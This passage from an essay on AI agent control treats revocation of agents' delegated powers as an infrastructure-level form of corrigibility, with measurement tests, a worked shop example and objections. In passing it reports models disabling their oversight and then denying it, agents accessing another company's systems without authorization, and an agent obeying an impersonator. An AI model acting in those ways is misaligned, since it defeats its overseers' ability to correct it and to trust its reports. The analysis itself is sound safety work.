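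At least one earlier source also treats revocability as a form of corrigibility. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* calls a layer that enforces revocation "in effect, a system-level corrigibility mechanism". It adds that authorization limits what an agent may do, while alignment concerns what the agent will try to do, and that researchers in neither field specify which guarantees they can expect from the other.

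*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) makes much of the same argument without using the word "corrigibility". It compares training an agent to training a driver, and the systems outside the agent to traffic lights and speed cameras. Roads need both trained drivers and these external controls. The term "system-level" can cause confusion because this paper uses it for changes to the AI system itself, whereas *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* uses it for controls outside the agent.

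If "corrigible" is used in this wider sense, a company might apply it to a resistant agent because the bank can cut the agent off, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the agent accepts correction. The qualifier "infrastructure-level" should therefore stay. The infrastructure also needs further development, since *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes it as "less mature" in detecting and remedying harmful behaviour by agents.

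### A profile of what can be withdrawn

Most deployed agents are partly revocable, so asking whether an operator can revoke an agent's authority rarely has a useful yes-or-no answer. Five narrower questions work better:

- Which of the agent's powers can the operator withdraw?
- How long does each withdrawal take?
- Can the operator withdraw one power, or stop one agent, without affecting others?
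- What continues afterwards?
- Can the operator confirm that the power has gone?

The estimates for the coding agent's powers mostly answer the second and fourth questions. The third depends partly on how outside services are built. Chan and colleagues propose "agent channels", separate entrances for agents' traffic, so that a service could shut out agents during an incident and keep serving people. They also propose identifiers that link sub-agents to the agent that created them, so that a service could block one agent and its sub-agents instead of every agent from the same company.

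To check that revocation works, an operator needs a test that a broken system can't pass by accident. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes one. A user lets an agent query a database for an hour but revokes permission after 45 minutes. A query at minute 50 must fail, and the queries before minute 45 must succeed. Without the second condition, a database that refused every query would pass. The system must also properly handle any query still running when the user revokes permission. If a service offers no evidence either way, the operator can't tell whether revocation worked, a result that Zhu and Wang call "indeterminate".

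The same review gives each of three set-ups a separate rating on seven requirements. Two of them, a set of MCP tools within one company and Amazon's Bedrock Agents, get "substantial" for limiting how long authority lasts. The third, in which agents from two organisations work together, gets "none" because revocation doesn't pass between the organisations. All three get "none" for making sure authority narrows as it passes from agent to agent. The ratings are based on documentation, and the third set-up is only illustrative, so they don't measure how well any of the three would perform in practice.

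### Two shops with the same average

Suppose two online shops use the same customer-service agent. It can search the catalogue, read customer records, change delivery addresses, send emails and issue refunds. Both shops measure how long each power lasts after they revoke it, and both get an average of 12 minutes.

| | Shop A | Shop B |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 59 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Each of the other four powers | 15 seconds | 12 minutes |
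| Average | 12 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Selectivity | A separate token for each power | One token for all five powers |
| What continues | Refunds waiting at the bank | Emails scheduled with the mail provider |
| Confirmation | The bank lists the waiting refunds | The mail provider doesn't list scheduled emails |

If the agent starts issuing a mistaken $40 refund every minute, Shop A could lose $2,360 after revoking its access, and Shop B $480. If the agent instead starts copying one customer record a second, it could copy 15 more at Shop A and 720 more at Shop B. Shop A has the worse refund problem and Shop B the worse privacy problem, but the average is the same for both.

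The average also leaves out whether a shop can revoke one permission without revoking the rest. Shop A can stop refunds while the agent keeps answering questions. Shop B has to shut down its whole help desk to stop refunds, so its staff may hesitate when they only suspect a problem.

A shop could improve on a plain average by weighting each delay by the harm the agent could do in that time, but somebody would have to guess how likely each kind of misuse is. A weighted score also can't account for missing information, so if Shop B leaves out the scheduled emails because it can't measure them, its score looks better than it should. Setting a separate limit for each power is safer. A shop might require refunds to stop within two minutes and catalogue searches within a day, and Shop A would then see at once that it fails the refund limit.

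### Objections

Soares and colleagues would probably object that none of this is corrigibility. They thought it unwise to build a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot", because a sufficiently intelligent agent might get around restrictions that look solid to people. They compared this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil, when a better design wouldn't burn the bread at all.

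Revocation can't make a hostile agent safe, and this limit matters more as agents become more capable. But nobody can yet guarantee an agent's motives, so an operator needs some protection in case training fails. An attacker can also modify an agent that was well designed. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proves that no general procedure can verify whether an arbitrary agent is safe after such a hack, although checks over a limited number of steps remain possible. Anyone who reserves "corrigibility" for motives can call the other property revocability, and the two premises will still hold.

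Stopping the model is often enough if the agent was simply faulty, its tokens expire soon, and it left nothing scheduled. Otherwise, its tokens and unfinished work remain.

Refusing requests can itself cause harm. For example, a sub-agent whose credential lapses can leave a server half updated. Perez compares this to a chemical plant, where cutting the power suddenly can cause the explosion or leak that the operators wanted to prevent. Qualified staff therefore shut the plant down in a set order. Machinery standards likewise distinguish between cutting the power at once and bringing the machine to a controlled stop first.

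An operator can do the same with an agent by withdrawing its powers in a planned order. The company might end the coding agent's payment permission immediately but let it keep access to one server for five minutes, which is long enough to restore the old version. This is reasonable when the agent has made a mistake, but if the agent might be hostile, the company should cut all access and have a person repair the server.

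People can also press a stop button without good reason. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising the emergency buttons on its escalators because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider's clothing caught in an escalator and strangled the rider. An operator that makes revocation very hard to trigger by mistake similarly risks that people won't stop an agent in time when they need to.

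The hardest case for the infrastructure argument is an agent with access that nobody gave it. Perez notes that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, Hugging Face stopped them without knowing whose they were. An operator can't revoke access it never granted and may not know about. A revocability profile covers only delegated powers, so the operator also needs to restrict what the agent can reach over the network, and other companies still have to defend their own systems.

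### What a cooperative agent adds

An agent that stops when told can shorten the delay considerably. Let c be the chance that it obeys a stop notice, n the time the notice takes to arrive, and W the time until the verifiers refuse its requests. If a disobedient agent continues until the verifiers stop it, then:

average delay = c × n + (1 − c) × W

Suppose the notice takes 5 seconds, the mail provider takes 15 minutes to refuse the agent, and the agent obeys 90% of the time. The average delay is 94.5 seconds. Halving the provider's delay reduces the average to 49.5 seconds, and raising the chance of obedience to 95% instead reduces it to 49.75 seconds. On average, an operator can make up for slow verifiers with a more cooperative agent, or vice versa. Santos-Grueiro's tests suggest that strong models usually comply if the notice reaches them in time.

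However, halving the provider's delay cuts the worst case from 15 minutes to seven and a half, while a more obedient agent leaves it at 15. The value of c may also fall when the operator most needs the agent to stop. An agent that has misread an instruction will probably still obey a stop notice, but one that is working against its operator may not. Soft-fail in browsers had the same weakness, because the revocation check was most likely to fail during an attack.

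Reliable revocation may also give an agent less reason to resist. In the first example above, deception benefited the agent only if it lowered the chance of a shutdown by more than 10 percentage points. An agent that can tamper only with its own machine may not be able to lower the chance that much if the bank and the code host will refuse its requests anyway. It could still gain by persuading the operator not to revoke anything. Soares and colleagues would still worry, because they consider it dangerous to run any program that searches for ways to harm its creators, even if they expect the search to fail.

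Chan and colleagues warn that if companies could easily undo agents' mistakes, developers would have less reason to build effective oversight and users less reason to monitor their agents. Similarly, developers might train agents less carefully if they could quickly revoke the agents' authority.

An agent's cooperation is most useful for dealing with what keeps running after a revocation. A cooperative agent can list the jobs it has scheduled, cancel them, and report which services it gave tokens to. The company may have no other record of some of these. But the company should check the agent's list with the services, because models in some experiments that Perez cites disabled their oversight and later denied it.

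An agent can also be too cooperative. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges because a stranger told it to, and the stranger had only changed his display name to match the owner's. To prevent this, the operator should sign its stop notices, and the agent's software should check the signature before the model acts on the message.
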